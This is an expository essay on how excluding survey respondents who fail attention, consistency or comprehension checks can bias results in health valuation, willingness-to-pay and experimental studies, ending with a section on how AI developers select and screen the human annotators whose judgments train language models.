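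These are worst cases, and a researcher can narrow the range by assuming something about the people who failed. For example, if their support for A is within 20 percentage points of everyone else's, then between 40% and 80% of them support A, and so do between 56% and 64% of the whole sample.

### Health values before and after exclusion

*Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) is a mild case. Interviewers visited 996 adults at home in England, and each valued ten health states using time trade-offs. Devlin and colleagues dropped the time trade-off answers of 84 people. Of these, 23 had given all ten states the same value, and 61 had valued the worst possible state no lower than the mildest one they saw. Devlin and colleagues thought these people had misunderstood the task or not engaged with it. They wanted to exclude as few people as possible, and said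 they were trying not to remove answers just for being inconvenient.

Feng, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, repeated the analysis with everyone included. The value of the worst state rose from −0.285 to −0.189. A negative value means that people consider the state worse than being dead. A treatment that restored someone from that state to full health for ten years would gain 12.85 quality-adjusted life years with the exclusions and 11.89 without them. If NICE applied these values with its current thresholds, excluding 8% of respondents would justify spending about £24,000 to £34,000 more on each patient.

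The second exclusion rule also removes every complete non-trader, because a non-trader values even the worst state at 1 and can't value the mildest any higher. The remaining sample was therefore certain to contain none, however many there are in England.

Exclusion removed a larger share of some groups than others. Judging by their figures for the sample before and after exclusion, Devlin and colleagues dropped about 18% of people whose main language was not English, compared with 8% of those whose main language was English. They also dropped about 14% of people whose health limited their daily activities a lot, compared with 8% of people with no such limits. The numbers are small (the 18% is 12 of 65 people). People with weaker English may well have misunderstood the interview, which is a good reason not to rely on their answers, but their views on illness may still differ from everyone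 else's.

Decisions about the respondents who were kept made even more difference. For example, 150 of them valued more than one state at exactly zero. Feng and colleagues assumed that these people were unwilling to go lower, and treated each of those zeros as "zero or less". Without any adjustments of this kind, the worst state would have had a value of −0.110. They also built their model so that a state could never gain value by getting worse, so the consistency of the published values in this respect doesn't show whether the respondents were consistent.

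In Hungary, Ruzsa, Rencz and Brodszky (2022), in *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology*, had much worse data. They surveyed 2,001 people online, each of whom valued five descriptions of life with a skin disease. Of these, 317 would give up no time for any of the five. The other 1,684 gave up some time, and the researchers kept fewer than a third of them:

| Reason for exclusion | Removed | Left |
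|---|---|---|
| Gave the same value to all five | 296 | 1,388 |
| Answered too quickly or too inconsistently | 656 | 732 |
| Used only two values and gave the higher one to the worst condition | 207 | 525 |

Ruzsa and colleagues had good reasons for screening respondents. In 39% of cases, people had spent ten seconds or less deciding how many years of life they would give up. But the researchers had not decided in advance what counted as too quick or too inconsistent, so they tried many combinations of limits before choosing. They rejected excluding everyone who valued any condition below the worst one, because this would have removed nearly half of the people whose answers varied at all. Instead, they tolerated differences of up to 0.10. The last step in the table then happened to remove everyone who was still inconsistent to any degree, which had the same effect as the rule they had rejected.

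Ruzsa and colleagues report that screening improved the sample's response times and consistency, which was almost inevitable because they had selected people for speed and consistency. They also found only small demographic changes, with the share of people over 45 rising from 56.5% to 60.8% and the share with degrees from 18.9% to 22.0%. This is reassuring about age and education, but people of the same age and education can want different things. The 525 people who passed screening gave the worst condition an average value of 0.496. If the 1,159 excluded people could have held any value from 0 to 1, the average for all 1,684 could lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.84.

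Screening may also have missed some careless respondents. The slider they used to answer started at five years, which corresponds to a value of 0.5. Among those who remained after screening, 0.5 was still the most common value for the worst condition, though many may have chosen it deliberately because it is a round number.

Ruzsa and colleagues treated non-traders differently from the English researchers. They accepted that someone might refuse to trade for ethical or religious reasons, so they left the 317 out of the statistical model but counted them in the final values, with a value of 1 for every condition. Judging by the published figures, they gave non-traders a weight of about 16%, their share of the original 2,001. This gives the worst condition a value of 0.58. If they had used the non-traders' share of the 842 people left after screening, 38%, the value would have been about 0.69.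 The lower weight seems more sensible, but it assumes that everyone excluded for careless answers would have traded some time if they had answered carefully.

### Paying for something worthless

Excluding people can be a mistake even when it barely changes the average. *Irrational Responses in Contingent Valuation* (He, Florkowski and Jordan, 2002) analyses a telephone survey about drinking water in the US state of Georgia. Contingent valuation means asking people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, in this case changes to a federal law that would raise water bills. Half of the respondents named the most they would pay each month, and the other half said yes or no to a particular amount. Everyone was then asked whether the changes would make their water better, worse or no different.

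In the first half, 139 people answered both questions. Of these, 57 expected no improvement, and 38 of the 57 had still offered money. In the second half, 51 of 159 expected no improvement, and 18 of them had agreed to pay. He and colleagues called the offers from these people irrational and estimated the average monthly payment in three ways:

| What the researchers did with the irrational answers | Named an amount | Said yes or no |
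|---|---|---|
| Kept them | $10.24 | $17.52 |
| Counted them as zero | $7.71 | $11.44 |
| Deleted them | $10.19 | $21.67 |

Deleting the 38 people in the first half barely changed the average, because they had offered about as much as everyone else. But it reduced the share of this half who expected no improvement from 41% to 19% (19 of the remaining 101). Deleting them amounts to assuming that they would have given typical answers, which is hard to believe of people who think the project is useless. In the second half, deletion even raised the average, though the difference was not statistically significant. He and colleagues conclude that if these answers bias the average, deleting them doesn't correct it.

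They also mention a common defence of deletion, that it does no harm if the people removed resemble the rest in their personal characteristics. The people removed from this survey did resemble the rest in this way, but their beliefs about the project differed from those of most other respondents. The Hungarian study could have the same problem, despite the similar ages and education levels.

It isn't clear that these people were irrational, though. He and his colleagues considered whether they were offering to pay for improvements to other people's water, but saw no convincing reason why anyone would expect such improvements if their own water would stay the same. But a woman whose tap water is already clean might reasonably expect the law to help a town where the water isn't. The interviewer had also asked people to think about future problems with their water, so "the same" could have meant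 that the law would stop it getting worse. Researchers should keep offers made for reasons like these, but it is better to count an offer as zero if the person made it to please the interviewer.

### Choosing the rule afterwards

The average household in Georgia would pay between $7.71 and $21.67 a month for the law, depending on the form of the question and how the researchers handled the odd answers. A supporter of the law could defend the highest figure, and an opponent could defend the lowest. He and colleagues dropped one woman who had offered about 16 times the average, and that alone lowered the average by roughly a tenth.

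No standard rule would prevent this. In *Exclusion Criteria in National Health State Valuation Studies* (2016), Lidia Engel and colleagues reviewed the rules used in national health surveys. Devlin and colleagues cite this review to show that researchers commonly exclude people who value every state the same or contradict themselves. But researchers disagree about how much contradiction is too much. *In search of a ‘pan-European value set’* (Sajjad, Versteegh and colleagues, 2023) compares twelve European surveys and shows that the rules differed between countries. Researchers in Spain, Poland and Portugal excluded people for "serious" contradictions, where someone valued a worse state more than 0.5 above a better one. A respondent who gives the worst state 0.6 and a milder one 0.4 would therefore stay in the Spanish data, but Ruzsa and colleagues would have removed him. Sajjad and colleagues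 kept each country's exclusions when they combined the results, because local researchers might have had good reasons for them.

*Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease* (Hughes, Lenny and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of exclusion rule can matter. Fabry disease is a rare inherited condition that can damage the nerves, heart and kidneys. In the main analysis, 1,175 members of the British public valued nine descriptions of the disease, with utilities ranging from 0.465 for pain alone to 0.033 for severe disease with kidney failure. The researchers had already removed 47 people who finished in under 10.5 minutes, half the median time. They then repeated the analysis under seven other exclusion rules.

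The average values followed the expected order of severity under all seven rules, but their levels changed. Excluding people who didn't rate pain as the least severe condition gave the highest values. Excluding people for that reason or either of two others gave the lowest. Five of the rules produced some average values below zero. This matters for patients because extending someone's life in a given state adds quality-adjusted life years if the state's value is even slightly above zero, and subtracts them if it is slightly below.

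The stable order is also better evidence under some exclusion rules than others. When the researchers kept only people who had rated pain as the least severe condition, pain was certain to have the highest average. But pain also had the highest average in the main analysis, which didn't require that rating, so the finding doesn't depend on the circular rule.

Two of the study's authors worked for Takeda, which sells a treatment for Fabry disease. The paper describes the results under all seven rules, so readers can see how much the results depend on the choice of rule. A less open team could have tried all seven and published only one. If there were no real effect and each analysis had a 5% chance of finding one anyway, seven independent analyses would have a 30% chance of finding at least one. Analyses of the same survey overlap a great deal, so the actual chance would be lower than 30%,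 but usually higher than 5%.

This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers will probably look for bad respondents when a result surprises them but may never look when they get the result they expected.

### Checks made after an experimental treatment

In experiments, researchers assign people to groups at random so that the groups are alike, on average, in everything except the treatment. If the researchers then exclude people who fail a check, and the treatment affected who failed, the groups are no longer alike in this way.

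Suppose researchers want to know whether a long explanation of a health programme wins more support than a short one. In fact the length makes no difference. Each group has 250 people who are interested in health policy, of whom 80% support the programme, and 250 who aren't, of whom 40% do. After reading, everyone answers a question about the text, and the researchers exclude those who get it wrong:

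| | Short explanation | Long explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Interested people who pass | 250 of 250 | 250 of 250 |
| Uninterested people who pass | 200 of 250 | 50 of 250 |
| Support among everyone | 60% | 60% |
| Support among those who pass | 62% | 73% |

The long explanation now seems to raise support by 11 percentage points, but its only effect was to bore the people who were less likely to support the programme, so they stopped reading and were excluded.

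Peter Aronow, Jonathon Baron and Lauren Pinson (2019) showed in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* that excluding these subjects can seriously bias the results. A manipulation check asks whether a participant noticed or understood the treatment, so it has to come afterwards, when the treatment may already have affected who passes. Even if the same number of people pass in each group, the kinds of people who pass may differ. An attention check before the treatment avoids this problem because the treatment can't affect who passes. The results then apply only to attentive people, but the comparison between the groups is still fair.

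### Rejecting a premise or rejecting a moral view

Misunderstanding can be especially hard to tell from disagreement when a survey asks about morality. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments in which people compared imaginary populations. The first described a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. The average answer was about 75%, or three happy people for every unhappy one.

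One explanation is that people think suffering matters more than happiness. Another is that they give the two equal weight but think torture is more intense than falling in love. To distinguish these explanations, Caviola and colleagues ran a version in which the feelings were mild and exactly equal in intensity. They told participants that anyone in this world who had an hour of each would consider the two hours together neither good nor bad. Participants had to say whether they accepted this, and the researchers excluded the four who rejected it, along with one who had no valid participant ID. Among the remaining 278, the average answer was about 61%.

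The four may have misread the instructions, or they may have thought that happiness and suffering can't be measured on the same scale, or that an hour of happiness never cancels out an hour of suffering. Someone who held the last view might have asked for a world with no unhappy people, and excluding her would remove one of the strongest opponents of equal weighting. Caviola and colleagues asked participants only whether they accepted a claim about how the people in the imaginary world felt, not whether they themselves gave happiness and suffering equal weight. The distinction is sensible, but someone with firm views about suffering may find it hard to keep the two questions apart.

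In this case the exclusions could hardly have mattered, since the average would have been about 60% if all four had answered 0% and about 62% if they had all answered 100%. The researchers excluded many more people from the first two experiments for failing attention and manipulation checks, 55 of 529 in one and 75 of 431 in the other. Even if all of them had answered 0%, the averages would have been about 67% and 58%, still above half.

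The second experiment also compared answers between four groups, who read about mild or extreme happiness and mild or extreme suffering. Those comparisons are less secure, because what people read may have affected whether they passed the checks. The groups ended up with 82 to 97 members each.

After answering, 17% of participants in the equal-intensity version said they had not assumed that the two feelings were equally intense, even though they had accepted that premise. About half of them had imagined stronger happiness, and the rest stronger suffering. Caviola and colleagues kept them in the main analysis, then repeated it without them and got the same result. This makes it less likely that a simple misunderstanding explains the result, although a few people may have agreed that the feelings were equal because they had just been told so.

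A stricter researcher could have reached a very different conclusion. The most common answer in the equal-intensity version was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, as someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally would. If the researcher had decided that anyone who accepted equal intensity and then asked for more happiness had contradicted themselves, she would have excluded the other 63% and found that everyone left weighed suffering and happiness equally. Caviola and colleagues point out that this is not a contradiction, because someone can believe that a life is bad overall even if the person living it disagrees.

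### What happens if everyone stays in?

Keeping careless answers also biases the results. The problem is worst with rare opinions, because random answering makes them look more common than they are. Suppose that 2% of people think the health service should refuse to treat smokers. In a survey of 1,000 people, 900 answer a yes-or-no question about this honestly and 100 answer at random. Eighteen of the honest respondents say yes, and so do about 50 of the others. The survey puts support at about 6.8%, more than three times the true figure. Any description of the supporters based on this survey would also be unreliable, because about 50 of the 68 answered at random.

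Random answers can also make unrelated opinions look connected. Suppose the survey asks about a second view that 2% of people hold, and that honest respondents who hold the first view are no more likely than others to hold the second. About 25 of the 100 random respondents will say yes to both questions, but on average fewer than one honest respondent will. As a result, 37% of those who say yes to the first question also say yes to the second, compared with 5% of everyone else.

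Random answers make the health values of different illnesses look more alike. Suppose that the true value is 0.95 for a rash and 0.30 for constant pain. If a fifth of respondents pick a value between 0 and 1 at random, the averages will be 0.86 and 0.34. A treatment that reduced constant pain to something as mild as the rash would then seem a fifth less valuable than it is. This may explain why the value of the worst state rose when Feng and colleagues put the 84 excluded people back into the English data. If most of the 84 were careless, the value without them is closer to what the public thinks, and including them would understate how much patients gain from treatment.

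A good check can remove most of this bias. Suppose the survey about smokers includes an attention check that 80% of the random respondents and 3% of the honest ones fail. Excluding everyone who fails lowers estimated support from 6.8% to 3.1%. A dominance test that half of the random respondents fail would lower it only to 4.6%, if honest supporters and opponents were equally likely to pass.

But suppose all 18 honest supporters fail the dominance test because of their view. The estimate then falls to 2.8%, which is closer to the truth than either of the other results. About 25 people in the remaining sample say the health service should refuse to treat smokers, and none of them believes it.

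## What can be done instead of excluding them?

Researchers can keep everyone in the sample and limit the effect of careless answers by estimating how noisy each person's answers are, comparing people's choices under different wordings, or helping people answer better. But each method depends on an assumption about what the odd answers mean, and a wrong assumption can distort the result as badly as exclusion does.

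### Giving noisy answers less weight

The standard logit formula assumes that random error is equally large for everyone. An analyst can relax this by multiplying the difference in value by a scale, λ, that varies between people:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(V_A − V_B)))

Suppose A is worth 2 units more than B. A person with a scale of 1 chooses A 88% of the time, a person with a scale of 0.5 chooses it 73% of the time, and a person with a scale of 0 chooses at random. The lower a person's scale, the less their choices affect the estimated weights, so a respondent who answers at random can stay in the data without doing much harm.

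Estimating a separate scale for each respondent works if people want the same things and differ only in how noisily they answer. Otherwise, the model will give a respondent with unusual preferences a scale near 0, much as root likelihood gives them a low score when it is calculated from average weights.

Analysts can also ask people how they chose. Campbell, Hutchinson and Scarpa (2007), in *Incorporating discontinuous preferences into the analysis of discrete choice experiments*, used a survey of 600 Irish adults about improving the countryside. Respondents chose repeatedly between two plans, which would cost them a certain amount in tax each year, and no action. Afterwards, interviewers asked which attributes they had considered. Of the 564 who answered, 36% had ignored at least one attribute and 31% had ignored the cost. The average value of an improvement depended heavily on what the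 model did with this information:

| Model | Average value per year |
|---|---|
| Same weights and same scale for everyone | €208 |
| Different scale for people who ignored attributes | €230 |
| Weight of zero on any attribute a person ignored | €126 |
| Both changes | €91 |

The values fall because, in the first model, the people who ignored cost made the whole sample look as if it hardly minded paying. Campbell and colleagues claim only that the costs in the survey didn't affect these people's choices, not that they are indifferent to money. The €91 therefore comes from people who did consider cost. Applying it to the others assumes that they would have been just as sensitive to cost if they had considered it. That is doubtful for someone who ignored cost because she would gladly have paid any of the amounts offered.

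The people who ignored attributes were not especially noisy, either. Campbell and colleagues estimated a scale of 1.42 for this group, compared with 1 for everyone else, which by their own formula means that the group's error variance was about half as high. That makes sense, because someone who cares only about rivers and lakes has an easy choice. Campbell and colleagues write that the variance was more than twice as high, but they seem to have inverted the ratio.

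### Who belongs in the careless class?

In a latent class model, the analyst assumes the sample contains several hidden groups, each with its own weights or its own rule for choosing. The model estimates how large each group is and how likely each respondent is to belong to it. One group might answer at random and another might refuse every trade-off. A respondent who is 90% likely to belong to the random group stays in the data but has little influence on the estimates for the other groups.

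Leamer and Lustig (2017), in *Inferences from stated preference surveys when some respondents do not compare costs*, applied this method to a US government survey about endangered marine species. Each of 11,459 people answered three questions, choosing among two protection plans with a yearly cost and a free option with no additional protection. The model included one group who weighed costs against benefits and five who followed simpler rules, such as always picking the free option. Only 23.4% of people fitted the group who weighed costs against benefits. The size of that group and the amount its members would pay varied considerably depending on which rules the model included. Leamer and Lustig call this troubling because they had not tried to list every rule that people might use.

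The model also can't distinguish between different reasons for following the same rule. A man may weigh costs against benefits and decide that even the cheapest plan costs more than the whales are worth to him. He then gives the same three answers as a protester who would refuse any plan. If random error leads him to accept a plan one time in ten, he has a 73% chance of refusing all three, while the protester is certain to refuse them. If the two types are equally common, the model will assign a 58% probability of protest to someone who refuses all three.

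A class for random answers has a similar problem, because people with unusual preferences can be assigned to it if the model has no class for them. Suppose that 10% of people answer at random and the other 90% pick the popular option 80% of the time. After ten questions, someone who picked the popular option five times has a 51% probability of belonging to the random class. For someone who never picked it, the probability is 99.9%, because a person answering at random is far more likely to give those answers than a person with the usual preferences. If the analyst adds a class for people with the opposite preferences, and it makes up 2% of the sample, that probability drops to about 4%.

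Some researchers still use these probabilities to exclude people. *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia* fixed every weight at zero for one class, called it the "garbage class", and removed everyone with more than a 50% chance of belonging to it. In the example above, this rule would remove the person who picked the popular option five times, although her chance of belonging to that class is only slightly above 50%. The researchers did try different numbers of classes, which gives people with unusual preferences a better chance of having a class of their own.

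To distinguish careless people from unusual ones, analysts need evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as reading speed, comprehension questions or people's own explanations. If members of the random class also finished quickly and misunderstood the instructions, carelessness becomes a much better explanation. But different kinds of evidence can conflict. Leamer and Lustig cite a 2011 latent class analysis of preferences about the Irish countryside, which estimated that 65% of respondents had ignored cost. In Campbell and colleagues' interviews, only 31% said they had.

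Response times can also help researchers interpret answers without dropping anyone. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) relies on the finding that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. If supporters of gender quotas answer slowly and opponents answer fast, some of the supporters may be giving the answer they think is acceptable. The paper first tests the method on questions where the expected result is known, such as which of two lines is longer, and then applies it to a representative British sample. For almost 40% of the questions in the British survey, the answers alone showed a significant difference between groups that the method contradicted.

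These contradictions can arise even when everyone reports their views honestly, because the method estimates the average strength of preference, not the number of people on each side. If 60 people in 100 favour a policy by 1 unit each and 40 oppose it by 3 units each, the average is 0.6 units against the policy, even though an honest majority supports it. The method also assumes that one person's units are comparable with another's, and that differences in response time mostly reflect strength of preference. Age affects response times too, and Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani advise adjusting for it when comparing age groups.

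### Learning from people whom the wording doesn't sway

Suppose researchers randomly give people one of two wordings of a question. When the wording favours option A, 80% choose A, and when it doesn't, 30% do. Each person sees only one wording, so researchers can't observe anyone giving inconsistent answers. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how they can still learn something about people's preferences.

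If the wording can only push people towards the option it favours, the 30% who choose A against the wording would also have chosen it with the wording's help. Likewise, the 20% who reject A when the wording favours it would always reject it. Half of the population therefore chooses consistently, and 60% of that half prefers A:

share of consistent choosers who prefer A = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60

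The calculation assumes that the wording doesn't change which option is better for people, and that people who choose the same option under both wordings really prefer it. The second assumption fails if some other bias affects them under both wordings.

It also assumes that nobody reacts against the wording. Suppose that 10% of people do, choosing A only when the wording favours the alternative. Then only 20% always choose A and 10% never do, so the share of consistent choosers who prefer A is two thirds, not the calculated 60%. Such people always pull the calculated share towards one half.

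The other half of the population chooses whatever the wording favours, so the researcher can't tell from their choices which option they prefer. If none of them prefers A, 30% of the whole population does, and if all of them do, the figure is 80%. To get a single figure, the researcher has to assume how their preferences compare with those of consistent choosers. The simplest assumption is that they are the same, which gives 60% again. But people may follow the wording because they don't care much about the choice. If most people who prefer A prefer it only slightly, while those who prefer the alternative feel strongly, more than 60% of the swayed half will prefer A.

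The 60% figure describes only half of the population. Some people would still accept it as the final answer, because they think that anyone the wording can sway has no preference worth counting.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Before the change, 49.1% of new employees joined, and afterwards 85.9% did. It follows that 63.2% of employees chose consistently, and that 77.7% of those wanted to join. The share of all employees who wanted to join depends on what one assumes about the rest:

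| Assumption about employees whom the default swayed | Share of all employees who want to join |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay | 75.0% |
| Swayed because they had less at stake | 69.2% |

The second row is hard to believe, because demographic groups with more consistent employees also contained more people who wanted to join. Goldin and Reck can't determine which of the last two rows is right, but both imply that a clear majority wanted the pension.

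The assumption matters less when the default has little effect. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) compares three ways of predicting how many people would be unvaccinated if everyone had to make an active choice. Goldin and Reck's method predicts 31.5%, a simple average of the choices under the two defaults predicts 32.3%, and a method based on response times predicts 33.8%. If the simple average gives both defaults equal weight, the first two figures imply that the default changed the choices of only about 4% of people, so the predictions from these two methods could not differ by much.

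Researchers can learn about some of the swayed people by making them easier or harder to sway. Suppose that in the first example, half of the respondents get more time to think, and their results are 70% and 35% instead of 80% and 30%. The share who always choose A rises from 30% to 35%, and the share who never do from 20% to 30%. Extra time has made another 15% of people consistent, and only a third of them prefer A. This suggests that the swayed people differ from the original consistent choosers, though those who remain swayed may differ again. The inference also requires that extra time doesn't change what people want. According to *Guidance or Misdirection?*, time to think made choices more consistent in an earlier experiment but also changed the weights people gave to different attributes.

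### Does feedback clarify preferences or change them?

If a respondent may have misread a question, the obvious remedy is to tell her so and let her answer again. *Guidance or Misdirection?* reports a randomised experiment on this with 626 Americans who had heart failure. In each choice question, they could pick either of two implanted devices or no device. The devices differed in how much longer they kept patients in better health, the risk of dying within 30 days, the risk of complications, and whether doctors could adjust them remotely.

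A practice question offered two devices that had risks but no benefits, so the researchers expected people to choose no device. In six trial interviews, three people chose a device but said, when asked, that they had made a mistake. In the main survey, 340 people (54%) chose a device. The researchers showed a random half of them a message explaining that the device wouldn't improve their daily activities and carried a risk of death or complications, then let them answer again. Of these 170 people, 121 (71%) still chose a device.

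If all of these people had misread the table, far more of them should have changed their answer. Some may have assumed that a device must have benefits the table left out, or preferred doing something about their illness to doing nothing. Others may have ignored the message as well. The researchers didn't ask for reasons, so they don't know how common each explanation was. Excluding everyone who failed would have removed more than half of the sample.

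Everyone then answered eight ordinary questions. Among people who had received feedback, 73% chose no device at least once, compared with 58% of those who had failed the practice question but received no feedback. The model's average probability of choosing no device rose from 9.6% to 18.0%.

The researchers had also expected feedback to make choices more consistent, but the scale fell by about 25%. For two options that differ by 2 units of value, this reduces the chance of choosing the better one from 88% to 82%. The effect varied between three latent classes:

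| Class | Share of the 340 | Scale with feedback, relative to none |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured devices | 63% | 0.94 (no detectable effect) |
| Favoured devices but disliked risk more | 21% | 0.18 |
| Least favourable to devices | 16% | 1.65 |

The figures for the two smaller classes are not very reliable. The second contains only about 70 people, and its estimated weights imply that they preferred a 5% risk of complications to no risk. The evidence for the overall fall in consistency is stronger.

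The feedback probably did clarify the task for some people. The message was true, and afterwards people valued having a device less, regardless of its features, as they would if they had started reading the table more carefully. But the message was only about the devices in the practice question, and those in later questions were supposed to offer some benefit. People who took the message as a hint that devices were the wrong answer would also have chosen no device more often. Clearer preferences should have made choices more consistent, but consistency fell, which suggests that the feedback unsettled at least some people. The researchers think some may have second-guessed themselves or worried about repeating a mistake. They suggest that good training before the survey may work better than correction during it, although practice questions can also influence answers.

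Researchers usually question only the answers they find surprising. In the experiments on axioms, some people changed their choices to fit whatever rule they had selected, and a respondent who hears that her answer looks odd may be just as compliant. It would be fairer to show everyone what their answer implies and ask whether they meant it. People who chose no device would have to confirm that they wanted no treatment, and the others that they accepted a risk for no listed benefit. The researcher could analyse both the first and the final answers. If the two differ, respondents' explanations would help show whether they had corrected a mistake or given in to the researcher.

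Deliberation gives people more help than a single message can. In a deliberative poll, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of the public answers a survey, reads briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again. The method suits questions that few people have thought about, such as how a health service should value a year in pain. It can fail if the briefing is slanted or confident speakers dominate the discussion, and people who agree to spend a weekend on health policy may not resemble those who refuse. Even when it works, the final answers show what participants think after learning about the issue, which may differ from what the rest of the public will accept.

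### Reporting exclusions so that readers can judge them

Researchers will still exclude some people, for example when a program has filled in the survey. They can guard against choosing rules to suit the result by registering the rules publicly before collecting data. The registered plan for *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses* describes an experiment in which participants receive one of three instructions about using AI before a creative writing task. The researchers will compare how often a detection method flags the texts in each group. They will also check whether the results change with other detection thresholds, and they commit not to exclude anyone because of a flag alone. That commitment is sensible because the instructions may affect who gets flagged, so removing those people would hide the effect the experiment is meant to measure.

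A publicly registered plan can still leave researchers too much discretion. For example, a plan might say that they will exclude people who fail a comprehension question only if this makes a meaningful difference to the results. Unless the plan defines a meaningful difference, they can decide whether to exclude these people after seeing the results both ways. Registration also doesn't make a circular rule fair, such as excluding everyone who favours patient charges.

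Readers therefore need to see the main result with and without the exclusions, and how many people each rule removed. With that number they can at least calculate the worst-case limits. Reporting the age, education and health of the people removed also helps, but their answers to the main question are the most useful information. In the earlier example about patient charges, the dominance test removed 400 people, of whom 350 favoured charges. If the researcher reported this, readers would see that the test had removed mostly supporters of charges, and they could add the 400 back to recover the even split.

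Researchers should also report anything they did to help people answer. The paper with the main results of the heart-failure survey didn't mention the feedback experiment, an omission that *Guidance or Misdirection?* acknowledges and corrects. Until the second paper appeared, readers of the first couldn't have known that the researchers had given 170 respondents (27% of the sample) a warning that made them less likely to choose a device.

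## How do AI developers decide whose judgments train a model?

Developers choose annotators in several steps, and at most of those steps an annotator can lose influence by disagreeing with someone. She may disagree with the developer's staff in a hiring test, or with other annotators once she has the job. Whether that is a good reason to drop her depends on what the developer wants from her. Disagreeing with the developer is a mistake if her job is to apply its policy, but it is useful information if the developer wants to know what the public thinks.

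### Where annotators drop out

Developers often hire annotators through contracting firms and crowdwork sites, so people who don't do that kind of work have no say. Many developers then screen the applicants. The best-known case is InstructGPT, the 2022 project in which OpenAI used RLHF to teach a language model to follow instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI screened applicants for the project. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. OpenAI's researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the replies. They also asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups. Applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time faced a "soft" rejection, meaning the cutoff was not absolute.

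A test like this passes and fails some people by luck. If it has 20 comparisons and a 75% cutoff, an applicant who would agree with the researchers on 80% of all possible comparisons still has a 20% chance of failing, and one who would agree on only 70% has a 42% chance of passing. The cutoff was also demanding. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so some of them might have failed a 75% test set by a colleague on that task.

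The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), includes a rough check on the effect of the screening. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without the screening test and used them only to evaluate the model. They agreed with each other about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, so the screening didn't produce a group that agreed more. Their preferences about the model's outputs were also similar, so unscreened annotators liked what the model had learned from screened ones. The comparison is little evidence about people whom those suppliers would never have recruited.

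Once annotators are at work, a developer can mix in gold-standard questions, which the designers have already answered, and remove anyone who gets too many wrong. Whether this is fair depends on the question. If a chatbot has only repeated the user's question, nobody has a good reason to rate the reply highly, and a high rating suggests that the annotator didn't read it. If the question is whether a joke is offensive, the gold answer is only the designers' opinion. Developers can also measure how often annotators agree with each other and remove those who often disagree with the rest.

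Combining the remaining judgments can also leave people out. If three of five annotators call a reply harmful, a majority vote gives it the same "harmful" label as a unanimous vote would, omitting the two who disagreed. Recording that 60% called it harmful would preserve the split.

Some developers screen much less for agreement. In a 2022 project, Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a small number whose work was very poor. Outsiders often can't tell how much annotators disagreed. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers give no figures for agreement in their methods sections.

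### What is the annotator's job?

Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators could have. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, which means their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer believes the decision is wrong.

Suppose an annotator thinks a chatbot may quote a song lyric containing a swear word, and the designers disagree. If her job is to apply the designers' judgment, she has made a mistake, and they can overrule her. If they want evidence about what the community finds offensive, her answer is one observation, and discarding it would bias the estimate. If she belongs to a group with authority over the decision, her answer is a vote, and the designers can't discard it just because they disagree with it.

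| What annotators contribute | Whom to recruit | What would justify removing someone |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgment, extended to new cases | People who judge as the designers would | Disagreeing with the designers too often |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Errors on questions with known answers |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Not answering seriously |
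| Authority to decide | A random or representative sample | Not being a genuine participant, as when a program answers |

The recruitment rules and the rule for removing people who diverge from the designers come from Coyne. The other removal rules follow from the purpose of each role. Coyne also advises against checking annotators against gold answers or each other when the aim is to learn a community's views or give people authority, because there is no reason to expect them to agree.

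OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so it made sense to screen annotators for agreement with them. But their instructions told annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. An annotator who thinks a reply is harmless but suspects OpenAI would disagree doesn't know which judgment to record. If she records her own, she may fail an agreement test without having misjudged anything.

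It is worse if a developer selects people who agree with it and then presents their judgments as the public's. Coyne compares this to what philosophers call agency laundering, because responsibility for harmful outputs seems to pass to the annotators while the developer keeps control.

Recent attempts to involve the public raise the same issue. In constitutional AI, a language model does the annotators' work by judging outputs against written principles, so it matters who chooses the principles. Anthropic's designers chose them at first, but a group of members of the public chose them for a later variant, Collective Constitutional AI. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had surveyed over 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, which sets out the behaviour it wants, then changed some rules and declined other suggestions.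 In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence rather than authority, because OpenAI decided which of their views to adopt.

Whether annotators can have authority is doubtful. Coyne agrees that a lone crowdworker has none, but argues that a group can acquire it if the group represents the population and the developer consents to be bound. However, a developer that can withdraw its consent whenever it dislikes the result keeps most of its control. In "jury learning", which Coyne classes as an example of the authority role, the system's builder chooses which groups sit on the jury and in what proportions, and that choice may determine the verdict.

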